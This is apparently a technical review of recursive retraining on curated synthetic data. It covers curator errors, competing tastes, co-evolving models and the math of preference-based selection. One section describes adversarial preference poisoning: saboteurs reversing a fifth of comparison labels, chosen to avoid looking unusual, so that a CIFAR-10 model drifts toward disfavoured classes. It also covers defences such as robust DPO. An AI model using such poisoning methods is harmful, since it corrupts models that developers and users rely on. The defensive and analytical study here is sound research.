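A second comparison in the same paper avoids this problem, but it is about models editing people's writing. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 students wrote essays on self-driving cars and revised them after expert feedback. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and feedback to three commercial models. The students' revisions were small and changed the meaning in many directions. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models made larger changes, which moved the essays in a common direction. Starting from human text therefore doesn't guarantee variety if the model is free to rewrite it. ToEdit avoids this by limiting which tokens the model may change.

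These findings also make h harder to measure. A developer might count the essays from Padmakumar and He's experiment as human data because people submitted them, but a model wrote about a third of the text in the assisted essays.

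## Curators who make mistakes or sabotage the data

The curation results so far assume that every choice follows a single reward, apart from the randomness of the K-way rule. Real curators misclick, get tired and disagree, and some may choose badly on purpose.

### Honest mistakes

Zhao and colleagues add an error ε to the curator's judgement r(x) of each output x, so the curator keeps x with probability proportional to e^(r(x) + ε). The error represents both one person's lapses and differences between people, and is drawn independently for each of the K outputs.

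Let Q(x) be the average of e^(r(x) + ε) over all these errors. For very large K, the update is

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · Q(x) / (mean of Q over the model's outputs).

This is the earlier update with Q in place of the weight w(x) = e^r(x), so the mean of Q rises each round by Q's variance divided by Q's mean.

If the error has the same distribution for every output, Q is the weight times a constant, and the constant cancels, so such errors have no effect when K is very large. With small groups, they slow the loop. Suppose each judgement either triples an output's weight or divides it by three, with equal probability. In the example with weights 3 and 1, a curator comparing the two outputs then keeps the better one 68 per cent of the time instead of 75. The better output's share rises from 50 to 58.9 per cent in the first round instead of 62.5, but it still eventually approaches 100 per cent. Zhao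 and colleagues prove that, for any K, the mean weight still rises to its maximum with errors of this kind.

Random choices are just as harmless. If a fifth of the choices are random, the mean weight still rises in each round, but by a fifth less.

The result changes when people judge some outputs more erratically than others. Suppose everyone gives a plain picture a weight of 2, while a divisive picture gets a weight of 5 in half of judgements and 1/5 in the other half. The plain picture has the higher average reward (0.69 against 0), but the divisive one has the higher Q (2.6 against 2). When K is very large, the odds in favour of the divisive picture grow by 30 per cent each round. But when curators choose between two pictures, they prefer the plain one about 60 per cent of the time, and the plain one takes over.

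Zhao and colleagues ask whether their small-group results extend to such uneven errors. The results don't extend to this example, since the mean of Q falls when K is 2.

The assumption that errors are independent is also a poor fit for people with consistent tastes. Someone who loves cats, for example, will overrate every cat in the group.

### Errors that always lean the same way

Some curators, such as language models that stand in for human judges, make the same errors in every round. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested such models on pairs of answers designed to reveal a bias toward flattery, padding, vagueness and other features. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4 per cent of the evaluations.

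Without human data, even a tiny error of this kind can change the outcome completely. Suppose users give tea a reward 0.01 higher than coffee's, so tea eventually takes over. If the curators consistently overrate coffee by 0.02, coffee takes over instead. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the initial model also produces slightly worse outputs, with rewards within η of the best, an error no larger than η can lead to a final model that shares no outputs with the error-free one. The theorem describes the limit of repeated retraining, though, and with differences as small as those in the example, it takes hundreds of rounds to get near that limit.

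With half human data and very large K, the same error only moves tea's share from 50.25 to 49.75 per cent. For finite K, Zhao and colleagues prove a general bound under the condition h > 1 − 1/K, which also guarantees convergence. If no reward is wrong by more than η, the total variation distance between the loops with and without the error never exceeds

ηρ / (4(1 − ρ)), where ρ = K(1 − h).

For groups of four and errors of up to 0.1, no set of outputs changes its share by more than 1.7 percentage points with 90 per cent human data, or 10 points with 80 per cent. For very large K, the proof shows only that the distance shrinks to zero as the errors do, and gives no rate. This result requires h to stay above the convergence threshold for every possible version of the distorted reward.

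### What saboteurs can do

These guarantees are useful when errors are small, but someone trying to damage a model can make large ones. Xiukun Wei and Xueru Zhang study this case in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*. They imagine a company that learns users' preferences from its own customers, then pays people to choose badly on a competitor's platform.

In their model, saboteurs make a fraction φ of the choices, using a weight s(x) of their own. For very large K and no human data, the update becomes

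pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · [(1 − φ) · w(x)/m + φ · s(x)/m_s],

where m and m_s are the means of w and s over the model's current outputs. Multiplying by w(x) and adding up over all outputs gives the effect on users:

change in mean weight = (1 − φ) · V/m + φ · C/m_s.

V is the variance of the users' weight, and C is its covariance with the saboteurs' weight. C is positive if saboteurs tend to favour what users favour, and negative if they tend to favour the opposite. The equation holds exactly if both means are finite, the data are unlimited and the learner is perfect.

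The honest term is never negative, so the mean weight falls only if the covariance is negative and the saboteurs' term is larger in magnitude than the honest one. Wei and Zhang also give upper and lower bounds for finite K, but their proof treats a negative covariance as if every pair of outputs contributed to it in the same direction. The bounds are therefore less reliable than the equation, which follows directly from the update.

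In the example of two equally common outputs with weights 3 and 1, saboteurs might keep the worse output whenever they see it. For very large K, the honest term is then 0.5 · (1 − φ) and the saboteurs' term is −φ. The mean weight falls in the first round only if saboteurs make more than a third of the choices. If they make a fifth of the choices, the mean rises from 2 to 2.2, compared with 2.5 without sabotage.

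In the long run, the same fifth can prevent the better output from taking over completely. The better output's share still reaches 100 per cent when people choose between two outputs, but it settles at about 85 per cent with groups of four and 70 per cent with very large groups. Larger groups help the saboteurs because a rare bad output is more likely to appear in them, and a saboteur needs only one.

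### The CIFAR-10 experiment

In Wei and Zhang's experiments, a fifth appears to be enough to do far more damage. The simulated users ranked the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with a reward of 10 for airplanes, 9 for automobiles and so on down to 1 for trucks. In each round, a diffusion model generated 50,000 images. A reward model trained on pairwise preferences selected 25,000 of them, and the diffusion model was retrained on those.

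The attacks reversed the preference in 20 per cent of the pairs, which the random version chose by chance. In the targeted version, an algorithm looked for reversals that would make the learned reward oppose the users' real one, without making the two so different that the manipulation would be obvious.

With honest preferences, the average reward and the share of airplanes both rose. Under the targeted attack, the reward fell steadily, and the model came to produce mostly horses, ships and trucks, the three least popular classes. The images remained recognisable, so a developer who checked only their quality could have missed the problem. In a similar experiment with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, rewards also fell and the model produced more images from the unpopular classes.

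With random reversals, the reward in the main run rose slightly and then fluctuated, and the model still produced a reasonable number of airplanes and automobiles. In one of two further runs, the reward kept rising in the later rounds, and in the other it slowly fell.

A separate one-round test compared five ways of choosing which pairs to reverse. The average reward was 6.36 with honest curation and between 5.47 and 5.65 under the attacks, while a model that produces all ten classes equally often scores 5.5. One round of sabotage therefore mostly cancelled the improvement that honest curation would have brought, and the reward clearly declined only when the rounds were repeated.

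Corrupting a fifth of the labels did so much damage because, according to the paper's pseudocode, the reward model that learned from the corrupted pairs then selected all the images, with no honest users choosing alongside it. In the equation, φ was 1 and s was the corrupted reward. Some labels also matter much more than others. With ten equally common classes, reversing the right fifth of all pairs can leave every class winning either four or five of its nine match-ups, which almost erases the ranking.

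Random reversals can't do this if there are enough pairs, because the more popular class still wins 80 per cent of the comparisons. The random run with falling rewards therefore suggests that the reward model learned from too few pairs or trained unreliably. Either problem may also have made the targeted attack look stronger.

Wei and Zhang conclude in their lay summary that even small, targeted manipulations can gradually misdirect a model. The experiment supports this for developers who train a reward model on users' choices, if a fifth counts as small. When the chosen images go straight into the training set, as they would for a generator trained on JourneyDB, each dishonest choice adds only one bad image.

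### Why human data did not restore the users' favourites

Wei and Zhang also added real CIFAR-10 images, in several proportions, to the training data under the targeted attack. The ten classes moved back toward being equally common, as they are in the real images, but the users' favourite classes did not rise above their share in those images. They conclude that a limited amount of real data does not protect the retraining loop from the attack.

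This is compatible with the stability theorems, which limit how far the model can move from the human data but not in which direction. The bound on the KL divergence holds no matter who does the choosing, because no growth factor can exceed K. The proof of convergence requires only that the selection rule stay the same from round to round. A loop curated entirely by saboteurs with fixed tastes is therefore also stable when h is above 1 − 1/K.

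The example with weights 3 and 1 illustrates this when curators choose between two outputs and 75 per cent of the data is human. People produce the two outputs equally often, and the saboteurs' preferences are the reverse of the users'.

| Who curates | Better output's final share |
|---|---|
| Honest users only | 54.1% |
| Four-fifths honest users, one-fifth saboteurs | 52.5% |
| Saboteurs only | 45.9% |

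All three loops converge and stay within about 4 percentage points of the human data, but only the first two give users more of what they like.

For very large K, the equation for the change in mean weight shows why more human data can't turn a loss into a gain. Let G be the change that one round of curation would cause at equilibrium. Curation adds G to the mean weight of a fraction 1 − h of the data, and the human data pull the mean back toward their own. The two effects balance when

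mean weight − mean weight of the human data = G · (1 − h)/h.

If G is negative, users end up with less than the human data would give them, whatever the value of h. A larger share of human data only reduces the loss. Whether this counts as protection depends on what the result is compared with. Real images kept horses, ships and trucks from taking over, but they couldn't produce the improvement that honest curation would have brought.

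Better human data would help more, because it raises the level the model is pulled toward. In their later paper on changing tastes, Wei and colleagues propose an algorithm that jointly chooses the composition of the human data and its share at the lowest cost. They designed it to preserve diversity, and their model does not include saboteurs.

### Defences

Recent defences mostly protect the step in which a model learns from people's preferences. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Its defence is based on the observation that some reversed labels do more harm than others. For simple models, the developer can calculate in advance how much reversing each pair would affect training. The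 defence removes the most influential pairs or gives them less weight, without trying to identify the corrupted ones.

Yang and colleagues tested this defence on 160,000 pairs of online posts, with 30 per cent of the labels reversed. They measured the KL divergence from a model trained on clean labels. Against an attack on the most influential pairs, removing those pairs reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. A large reduction was to be expected, because the defence deletes the kind of pair that this attack corrupts. Against an attack that steers the model toward a chosen target, the divergence with the defence was 0.118, only 9.3 per cent lower than with ordinary regularisation.

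The defence can lose useful information, because influential pairs are also informative when their labels are correct. When 20 to 30 per cent of labels were reversed, the defence combined with regularisation stayed closer to the clean-label model than ordinary DPO did on all three datasets tested. With fewer reversals, the lost information and the bias from regularisation could outweigh the benefit. The developer also needs an upper limit on the number of corrupted labels. Most of the tests used simple models, and none of them retrained a model on its own outputs.

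In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study a system that keeps collecting new comparisons as it learns, which is closer to a retraining loop. They prove an upper limit on the total shortfall from the best possible behaviour. Part of this limit grows with the square root of the number of comparisons, and part grows in proportion to the number of reversed labels. If saboteurs reverse a constant fraction of the labels, the limit on the average shortfall per comparison therefore never shrinks to zero. In simulations of four attacks, the method had a smaller shortfall than a version that gave all comparisons equal weight.

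Raters may also exaggerate to get their own way, without wanting to harm the model. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that a single such rater can make an existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly. In their example, the rater strongly disagrees with all the others and gains influence by claiming a strong preference about a feature that no rater actually cares about. But with k raters, any method that never rewards dishonesty achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. They propose estimating each rater's reward separately and taking the median, which removes most of the incentive to lie under additional assumptions about the available choices and data.

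A developer who scrapes curated images from the web can't use any of these methods, because the scraped data contain only the outputs that people kept. All of the methods require knowing which outputs people rejected, and the median also requires knowing who made each choice.

Developers could instead filter out curators whose choices are unusual. Wei and Zhang warn that this could remove the genuine preferences of minorities, and *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn’t Have to Collapse* treats conflicting honest tastes as a possible source of diversity. Wei and Zhang's targeted attack is also designed to avoid looking unusual. In their equation, a saboteur has exactly the same effect as an honest person with the same unpopular taste, so a filter based on choices alone can't tell them apart.

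## Curators who want different things

Honest curators can disagree with one another as sharply as users disagree with saboteurs. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn’t Have to Collapse*, which Ali Falahati, Mohammad Mohammadi Amiri, Kate Larson and Lukasz Golab presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines where a retraining loop ends up when its curators have competing tastes and there is no human data. By contrast, the curators that Zhao and colleagues study share one taste and differ only by random error.

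### The update with two rewards

In each choice, the curator uses a reward r₁ with probability q and a different reward r₂ otherwise. The number q can stand for the share of users with the first taste, or for a developer's decision about how much influence to give it. The update averages the two growth factors:

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · [q · H₁(x) + (1 − q) · H₂(x)].

For very large K, this becomes

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · [q · e^r₁(x)/Z₁ + (1 − q) · e^r₂(x)/Z₂],

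where Z₁ and Z₂ are the mean weights of the model's current outputs under the two rewards. It is the saboteur equation with a second honest taste in place of the saboteurs'.

Dividing by Z₁ and Z₂ can preserve both tastes, because each group then multiplies its favourite's share by the most when that favourite is rare. Suppose tea drinkers give tea a weight of 3 and coffee 1, and coffee drinkers do the reverse. When nearly every order is for coffee, Z₁ is close to 1, so tea drinkers' choices almost triple tea's share. When nearly every order is for tea, Z₁ is close to 3, so their choices hardly change that share.

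### How the groups divide the output

The theory defines two regions of high reward. Region 1 contains every output whose r₁ is within a small margin ε of its maximum, and region 2 is defined the same way for r₂. The theory assumes that the regions don't overlap, that the initial model produces some outputs in each, and that the growth factor of every output outside both regions stays below some fixed number less than 1. Under these assumptions, the share of outputs outside the regions shrinks to zero.

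How the two regions divide the rest depends on leakage, which occurs when curators using one reward pick outputs from the other region. Suppose every output in region 2 falls at least Δ₁ − ε short of the maximum of r₁. Outputs in region 1 fall at most ε short, so to a curator using r₁, an output in region 2 has at most

κ₁ = e^(−(Δ₁ − 2ε))

times the weight of one in region 1. This is the leakage factor for r₁, and κ₂ is its counterpart for r₂. In the café, both are one-third.

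Let a be region 1's share once nothing is left outside the two regions. Curators using r₁ pick from region 1 with probability at least a/(a + κ₁(1 − a)), and they make a fraction q of the choices. The next share is therefore at least q times that probability. If the share has settled at some a between 0 and 1, this requires a + κ₁(1 − a) to be at least q, which gives a lower limit. The same argument for region 2 gives an upper limit:

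(q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) ≤ a ≤ q/(1 − κ₂).

Neither region vanishes if q is above κ₁ and below 1 − κ₂. The paper proves that the share then eventually stays within these limits, apart from an arbitrarily small margin, even if it never settles on one value. As leakage disappears, both limits approach q.

If tea drinkers make 60 per cent of the choices, the interval runs from 40 to 90 per cent. When the rewards are constant within each region, as they are here, the update can be solved exactly for the final share:

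a = q/(1 − κ₂) − (1 − q) · κ₁/(1 − κ₁).

Tea settles at 70 per cent. Leakage favours the majority, and in this example it doubles the distance from an even split. If tea drinkers make a quarter of the choices or fewer, tea disappears. The theorem requires more than a third, which is somewhat stricter than necessary.

### Choosing from only a few outputs

These results assume a very large K. The paper shows that the error for finite K shrinks roughly as √(log K / K), but this rate is of little use for judging a choice among two or four outputs. Its test of different group sizes starts at 16.

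The finite-K update can be worked out directly for the café. The table assumes that both groups prefer their favourites equally strongly, and gives the share of choices a group must exceed for its favourite drink to survive.

| Weight of favourite to other drink | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 20 | Very large K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 50% | 37.5% | 27.5% | 25% |
| 10 to 1 | 50% | 29.5% | 13.2% | 9.1% |
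| Always picks favourite if present | 50% | 25% | 5% | 0% |

When curators choose from small groups of outputs, a rare drink often doesn't appear, so its supporters can't choose it. No growth factor can exceed K, the number of outputs in each group, so curators who make less than 1/K of the choices can't sustain a favourite that the other curators never pick over their own.

Rare favourites lose all protection when curators choose between two outputs at a time. Only pairs with one tea and one coffee can change the shares, and tea wins a fixed proportion of those pairs however rare it is. Tea takes over if that proportion is above one half, and coffee does if it is below. If the two groups of curators are exactly equal, selection favours neither drink, but the shares still drift at random until one drink is gone.

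When tea drinkers make 60 per cent of the choices and the weights are 3 and 1, tea's final share is 70 per cent for very large K, 90 per cent for K = 4 and 100 per cent for K = 2. In RLHF, people usually compare two drafts (K = 2), so a system trained only on the winners would lose the minority's favourite.

### Second choices and the bargaining result

Many real outputs are acceptable to everyone without being anyone's favourite. Suppose the café also sells cordial, and the two groups of drinkers are the same size. If both groups give cordial a weight of 2, its share holds steady against an even mixture of tea and coffee, because the mean weight of that mixture is also 2 for each group. At 1.5 cordial disappears, and at 2.5 it replaces both favourites. The theory rules out the last case by assuming that everything outside the two regions shrinks. According to the paper's appendix, such an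 output should count as a further region.

The paper also interprets the division between the regions as a bargain. In John Nash's theory of bargaining, each party has a fallback if talks fail, and the solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. A weighted version raises the gains to the powers q and 1 − q to reflect unequal influence. Here, each group's fallback is the average reward it would get if the model produced only the other group's favourites.

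For example, suppose each group gives its favourite drink a reward of 10 and the other drink 0, and tea drinkers make 60 per cent of the choices (q = 0.6). If the model produces tea a fraction α of the time, tea drinkers gain 10α and the other group gains 10(1 − α). The weighted product is 5.10 at 60 per cent tea, compared with 5.00 at 50 per cent and 4.99 at 70 per cent. The maximum is at α = q however large the rewards are, because doubling one group's rewards multiplies every product by the same number. There is almost no leakage when the rewards differ this much, so for very large K the loop also settles at 60 per cent.

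However, the theorem compares only mixtures of the two favourites. Suppose both groups give cordial a reward of 8. A model that produced only cordial would give everyone 8, whereas the 60:40 mixture gives tea drinkers an average of 6 and coffee drinkers 4. Cordial is also better by Nash's criterion, with a product of 8. But the loop removes it, because its growth factor in that mixture is 2e^(−2), or 0.27. A reward of 8 instead of 10 gives cordial about one-seventh of the weight, and support from both groups doesn't make up for that.

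### Experiments with competing rewards

The first experiment used points in a plane, and each reward was minus the squared distance from its own centre. The model was a single Gaussian cluster for the first ten of 50 rounds and a mixture of two clusters after that. When the centres were far apart, the two clusters settled near them and both reward variances stayed positive. The variances dropped sharply when the researchers moved the centres to about 2 apart, and at shorter distances the points gathered at a compromise between the centres.

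The large-K update predicts a transition of this kind. If the groups are equal and all the points lie midway between centres a distance d apart, a point at distance s from the midpoint toward one centre has growth factor e^(−s²) · cosh(ds). Here cosh(y) is the average of e^y and e^(−y). For small s, the growth factor exceeds 1 only if d is above √2, or about 1.4, though this threshold depends on how the choice rule scales the rewards. Since the model could form at most two clusters, the experiment couldn't show whether a third, compromise cluster would have survived alongside the other two.

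For CIFAR-10, the team followed the set-up of Ferbach and colleagues for 25 rounds. Each reward was a constant times the classifier's probability for one favoured class. The table shows the entropy of the classes in the final model's output, which is zero if all the images belong to one class and 2.30 if all ten classes are equally common. The last column converts this entropy to the number of equally common classes that would produce it.

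| Curation | Class entropy | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| One preference | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Two preferences, 10:90 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Two preferences, 20:80 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Two preferences, 30:70 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Two preferences, 40:60 | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| Two preferences, 50:50 | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| Three equal preferences | 1.36 | 3.9 |
| Four equal preferences | 1.67 | 5.3 |
| Five equal preferences | 1.69 | 5.4 |

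More preferences preserved more classes. The Fréchet inception distance also improved, from 100 with one preference to 77.6 with two equal ones and 35.9 with five. Much of that improvement is probably due to the class proportions, because the real images are spread over all ten classes.

Two evenly matched classes would have an entropy of only 0.69. The measured entropy was 1.10, which means classes nobody favoured were still present after 25 rounds. According to the theory, these should eventually vanish, so part of the measured diversity may be temporary.

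The unequal groups produced much less diverse images than the theory predicts. With a 30:70 split, the entropy was 0.04, which means that one class made up more than 99 per cent of the images, although another class was the favourite in three choices out of ten. Without leakage, the large-K theory predicts a 30:70 division, with an entropy of 0.61.

Leakage is an unlikely explanation. For a 30 per cent group to disappear when K is very large, the leakage factor would have to be at least 0.43. If the constant in the reward was 5, as in Ferbach and colleagues' airplane run, the factor for confidently classified images was below 0.01. A small K could have caused the loss, but the paper doesn't state K for these runs. Imperfect training is another possibility.

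A second series on CIFAR-10 replaced the classifier with PickScore, ImageReward and LAION's aesthetic predictor, three programs that imitate human ratings of images. The Fréchet inception distance worsened to between 60 and 72 with one program, 52 to 58 with two, and about 44 with all three. The variance of a program's scores mostly survived only if that program was used in the selection. When PickScore and ImageReward were used together, for instance, the variance of the aesthetic score fell about as far as it did with a single program. Adding curators with different tastes therefore protects variety in the qualities they judge, but may not protect other kinds of variety.

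The text experiment used a small GPT-2 model and two target lengths. Each reward was the negative of the gap between an output's word count and its target. Over 20 rounds, the model's output lengths became more varied, as measured by entropy, when the targets were further apart than when they were close. Entropy alone doesn't show whether the lengths clustered at the two targets or spread out between them. The loop started with a pool of 1,000 human-written sequences and added new outputs to it, so curators could select human text again in later rounds.

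In the experiment closest to chatbot training, the researchers retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, for 30 rounds on answers selected for helpfulness, safety or an equal mixture of the two. Selecting for one goal made the model worse at the other, while the mixture kept both at competitive levels. About 60 per cent of the two-word sequences in the mixed model's output were distinct, compared with 47 to 49 per cent for the single-goal models. The mixed model's perplexity on held-out text still grew, but less than that of the single-goal models.

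### What survives without human data

*Embrace the Diversity*, an earlier workshop paper by Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, announced a proof that curation with two rewards avoids collapse. The ICML paper's abstract adds that this holds under certain conditions, but its conclusion still describes pluralism as a theoretically sound alternative to human oversight where human data are scarce.

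The theorem guarantees less than this suggests, because everything outside the favoured regions still disappears, as it does with a single reward. If only tea and coffee drinkers curate, the café stops serving water and gooseberry cordial, whichever group is larger.

With little leakage, each group effectively has its own single-reward loop within its region, so variety there lasts only if the rewards are the same for every output in that region. If tea drinkers slightly prefer green tea to black, and coffee drinkers have no preference between them, green tea displaces black tea.

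The paper's guarantee that reward variance stays positive doesn't rule this out. A model that produces only two drinks, in equal numbers, has a reward variance of 25 for each group if the group gives one drink a reward of 10 and the other 0. The variance comes from the gap in reward between the regions and would be the same if each region contained a thousand different drinks.

Adding human data would keep everything that people produce from disappearing, including outputs that only a small group prefers. Suppose tea drinkers make 20 per cent of the choices, with weights of 3 and 1 and very large K, so that tea would vanish without human data. If people produce the two drinks equally often, tea settles at about 16 per cent when a tenth of each training set is human data, and at about 38 per cent when half is.

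The guarantees for h above 1 − 1/K hold for curators who disagree but have fixed tastes, just as they do for saboteurs. If the groups' tastes change in response to the model, the long-run behaviour is an open problem. Wei and colleagues define such a loop, with human data and any number of groups, but leave its equilibria and stability to future work.

### When the owner and the public take turns

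In practice, an output may have to satisfy two curators in succession. A developer decides what to train on, and users then decide which of the new model's outputs to share. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, first posted in November 2025, model this as a loop with two participants, the owner and the public:

1. The owner selects from the available data, using a reward r_O.
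2. The developer trains the next model on the selection.
3. The public selects from the new model's outputs, using its own reward r_P.
4. The outputs the public kept join the data from which the owner selects next.

The theory assumes that, over time, these outputs swamp the original data. What happens then depends on how far the two sides' favourites overlap.

If the owner and the public have exactly the same favourites, the loop converges to those outputs in their original proportions, as it does with one reward. If the favourites overlap only in part, only the shared ones survive. For example, if the owner likes tea and coffee best and the public likes coffee and cordial best, only coffee remains. If there is no overlap, the paper concludes that the owner has more influence, because the loop keeps only the owner's favourites and the public decides which of them remain.

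The first two results agree with a simple calculation. For very large groups, one full cycle multiplies the probability of each output by e^(r_O(x) + r_P(x)), up to a constant factor. Repeated cycles therefore concentrate probability on the outputs with the highest sum of rewards, and any output that both sides rate highest has the highest possible sum.

The third result doesn't follow from the same calculation. Suppose the owner gives tea 10, cordial 8 and coffee 0, while the public gives coffee 10, cordial 8 and tea 0. The totals are 16 for cordial and 10 each for tea and coffee, so cordial takes over, whereas the theorem predicts tea. This calculation assumes that the owner selects from what the public kept. If the owner selected directly from the model's outputs, the public would have no influence.

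The owner has an advantage when each side chooses from small groups. Suppose the only options are tea and coffee, and the data start evenly divided. The owner weights tea over coffee 3 to 1, the public does the reverse, and both choose from pairs. The owner's selection raises tea from 50 to 62.5 per cent, and the public's lowers it to 50.8. Tea gains a little in each cycle and eventually takes over. With very large groups, the public's selection returns tea to exactly 50 per cent, but the released model still produces 75 per cent tea because it is trained right after the owner's selection. Researchers who measure only the model's outputs could mistake this for lasting control by the owner.

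In the simulations, the owner and the public each favoured points inside their own circle. When the circles overlapped, the points gathered in the overlap, as predicted. When they didn't, Falahati and colleagues report that the points gathered in the part of the owner's circle that the public liked best. They also trained GPT-2 with owners and publics that wanted answers of different lengths. In the run where the preferred lengths didn't overlap, the average length settled at around four words. The set-up description gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words, but the results caption says three to four, so it is unclear whether the owner won or the two sides compromised.

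Falahati's master's thesis, *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models* (2026), covers both the mixed and the sequential loop and concludes that the order of curation is critical. In the café, the arrangement determines which of the same three drinks remain when the groups are very large. If the two sides select in turn, only cordial remains, which both like fairly well. If one side or the other makes each choice, only tea and coffee remain, each of which one side loves and the other doesn't want.

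### The impossibility theorem

Falahati and colleagues also list three properties that one might want from a curation loop when the two sides' favourites differ:

- **Full coverage.** Outputs that only the owner likes best keep a positive share in the long run, and so do outputs that only the public likes best.
- **Symmetric influence.** The result stays the same if the owner and the public exchange rewards.
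- **Independence from the start.** Any two initial models that can produce every possible output lead to the same result.

The paper proves that the loop can't have all three properties at once. In the sequential loop, coverage is clearly the one lost, because whenever the two sides have different favourites in the paper's results, at least one side's favourite disappears. The abstract makes the broader claim that no recursive curation mechanism based on Bradley-Terry choices can combine the three properties.

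The mixed loop is a counterexample to that broader statement. Suppose a café offers only tea and coffee, with equal groups, weights of 3 and 1, and choices among four drinks. The loop settles at 50 per cent of each from any start that includes both, so it has full coverage and doesn't depend on the initial model. Influence is also symmetric, because exchanging the two groups' tastes changes nothing. The broader statement does hold in this example if choices are between two drinks, because every initial division is then an equilibrium.

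In less simple cases, the mixed loop does lose some desirable properties. If each group has several equal favourites, the final proportions of those favourites depend on the initial model. If the groups are unequal in size, their influence is no longer symmetric in the theorem's sense, although many people would consider it fair for a larger group to have more say. If the smaller group falls below the survival threshold, coverage fails too. The CIFAR-10 runs with splits of 30:70 or more uneven came close to this.

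A result is Pareto optimal if no other distribution of outputs would give both sides a higher average reward. According to a second theorem in *The Alignment Game*, no sequential scheme with unequal roles can have both this property and a unique result that doesn't depend on who goes first. The mixed loop has no first mover, but it can fail the Pareto test even when it passes the other three. In the café where everyone rates cordial 8, the loop eliminates cordial, and equal groups end up with half tea and half coffee. Each group's average reward is then 5, when cordial would have given both 8.

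## Two models trained on each other's curated outputs

Two models with separate curators can still influence each other through their training data. For example, an image generator may learn from captions that a text model wrote, while the text model learns from the generator's images. Gao and Li (2025) studied a simplified pair of this kind in *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models*. Each model lost diversity even when the other stayed fixed, and lost it faster when both kept changing. Images for rare texts also became uniform sooner than images for common ones. Adding outside information prevented the collapse.

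*When and How Human Curation Backfires*, which Yang Zhang, Xiukun Wei and Xueru Zhang presented at ICML in 2026, examines reward rather than diversity. Ferbach and colleagues proved that curation raises the average reward when a single model learns from its own outputs. With two models, more curation for one can lower its own long-run reward or the other's.

### What each model trains on

In every round, each model trains on a share h of human data, a share c of curated outputs, and raw synthetic data, meaning outputs that nobody selected. Each model takes a fixed fraction of these raw and curated outputs, called its borrowed fraction, from the other model. The two models may have different borrowed fractions, and the models may update at the same time or one after the other.

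The paper proves that if both models, not just one, have enough human data, the pair has exactly one equilibrium and approaches it from any starting point. Under the formula in the proof, each model needs more than 75 per cent human data, and the requirement becomes stricter as K grows. The proof also assumes that the training loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which is hard to verify for neural networks.

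Above the threshold, a second theorem limits the effect of the synthetic data. Each model's long-run reward is at most a constant times 1 − h above or below that of a model trained only on human data.

### Borrowed data that carry another taste

The simplest way for curation to backfire does not require feedback between the models. Suppose curators for one café model, the tea model, give tea three times the weight of coffee, while curators for a second, the coffee model, give coffee three times the weight of tea. People order the two drinks equally often, K is very large, and there are no raw synthetic data. The coffee model trains on half human data and half its own curated outputs, so it settles at 68 per cent coffee.

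Some of the tea model's curated data are outputs of the coffee model that coffee drinkers chose. The table shows what happens when the tea model's developer raises the share of curated data from 50 to 60 per cent, which lowers the share of human data from 50 to 40 per cent.

| Borrowed fraction | Tea's final share, 50% curated | Tea's final share, 60% curated |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.3% | 73.6% |
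| 20% | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| 41% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 42.9% | 41.1% |

When the borrowed fraction exceeds about 41 per cent, most of the tea model's curated data are orders for coffee, so adding more curated data makes tea rarer. This result depends on who selects the borrowed outputs. If the tea drinkers chose from the coffee model's outputs, they would pick tea 58 per cent of the time, and adding more curated data would make tea more common at any borrowed fraction.

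### How the other model's response changes the result

Curation can also backfire when the curated data would move a model toward a higher reward. Suppose a developer adds curated items to model A's training set without changing the amounts of other data. Let u be the direction in which the curated items alone would move A's parameters, and g the direction that raises A's reward fastest. If the angle between u and g is less than 90 degrees, the immediate effect is to raise A's reward.

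In the long run, however, model B learns from the changed A, and A then learns from the changed B. The paper's main theorem takes this into account:

change in A's long-run reward per unit of c = g · (S u) / (1 − c).

The matrix S converts the initial push u into the final change in A's parameters, accounting for B's response. The dot is an inner product, which is positive if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. The formula divides by 1 − c because raising the curated share by a given amount takes more added items when the share is already large.

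The paper calls this effect self-influence and the effect on B's reward cross-influence. Cross-influence has the same form, except that B's g and S replace A's and an additional matrix translates the push on A into a push on B.

In a simple linear system, S is the sum of a series. The first term is the original push, the second is what returns after one trip through the other model, the third is what returns after two trips, and so on. If only one model trains on the other's outputs, nothing returns, and S is the same as for a model on its own.

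### The text-and-image example

The paper illustrates a reversal with a text model and an image model, each described by two numbers. The text model's reward is its first number. Curated text pushes the model in the direction (1, −1), which raises the first number and lowers the second. This push is 45 degrees from the direction that increases the reward, so it looks helpful.

The two models then respond to each other. The text model copies the image model's numbers and adds c · (1, −1). The image model turns the text model's numbers (x, y) into

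(−9x + 6y, 6x + 3y) / 7.

At the equilibrium, the text model's numbers are c · (−0.5, −2.5). For c = 1, the image model's rule turns (−0.5, −2.5) into (−1.5, −1.5), and adding (1, −1) gives (−0.5, −2.5) again. The text model's reward falls by half a unit for each unit of curation, although the curated data pointed toward a higher reward.

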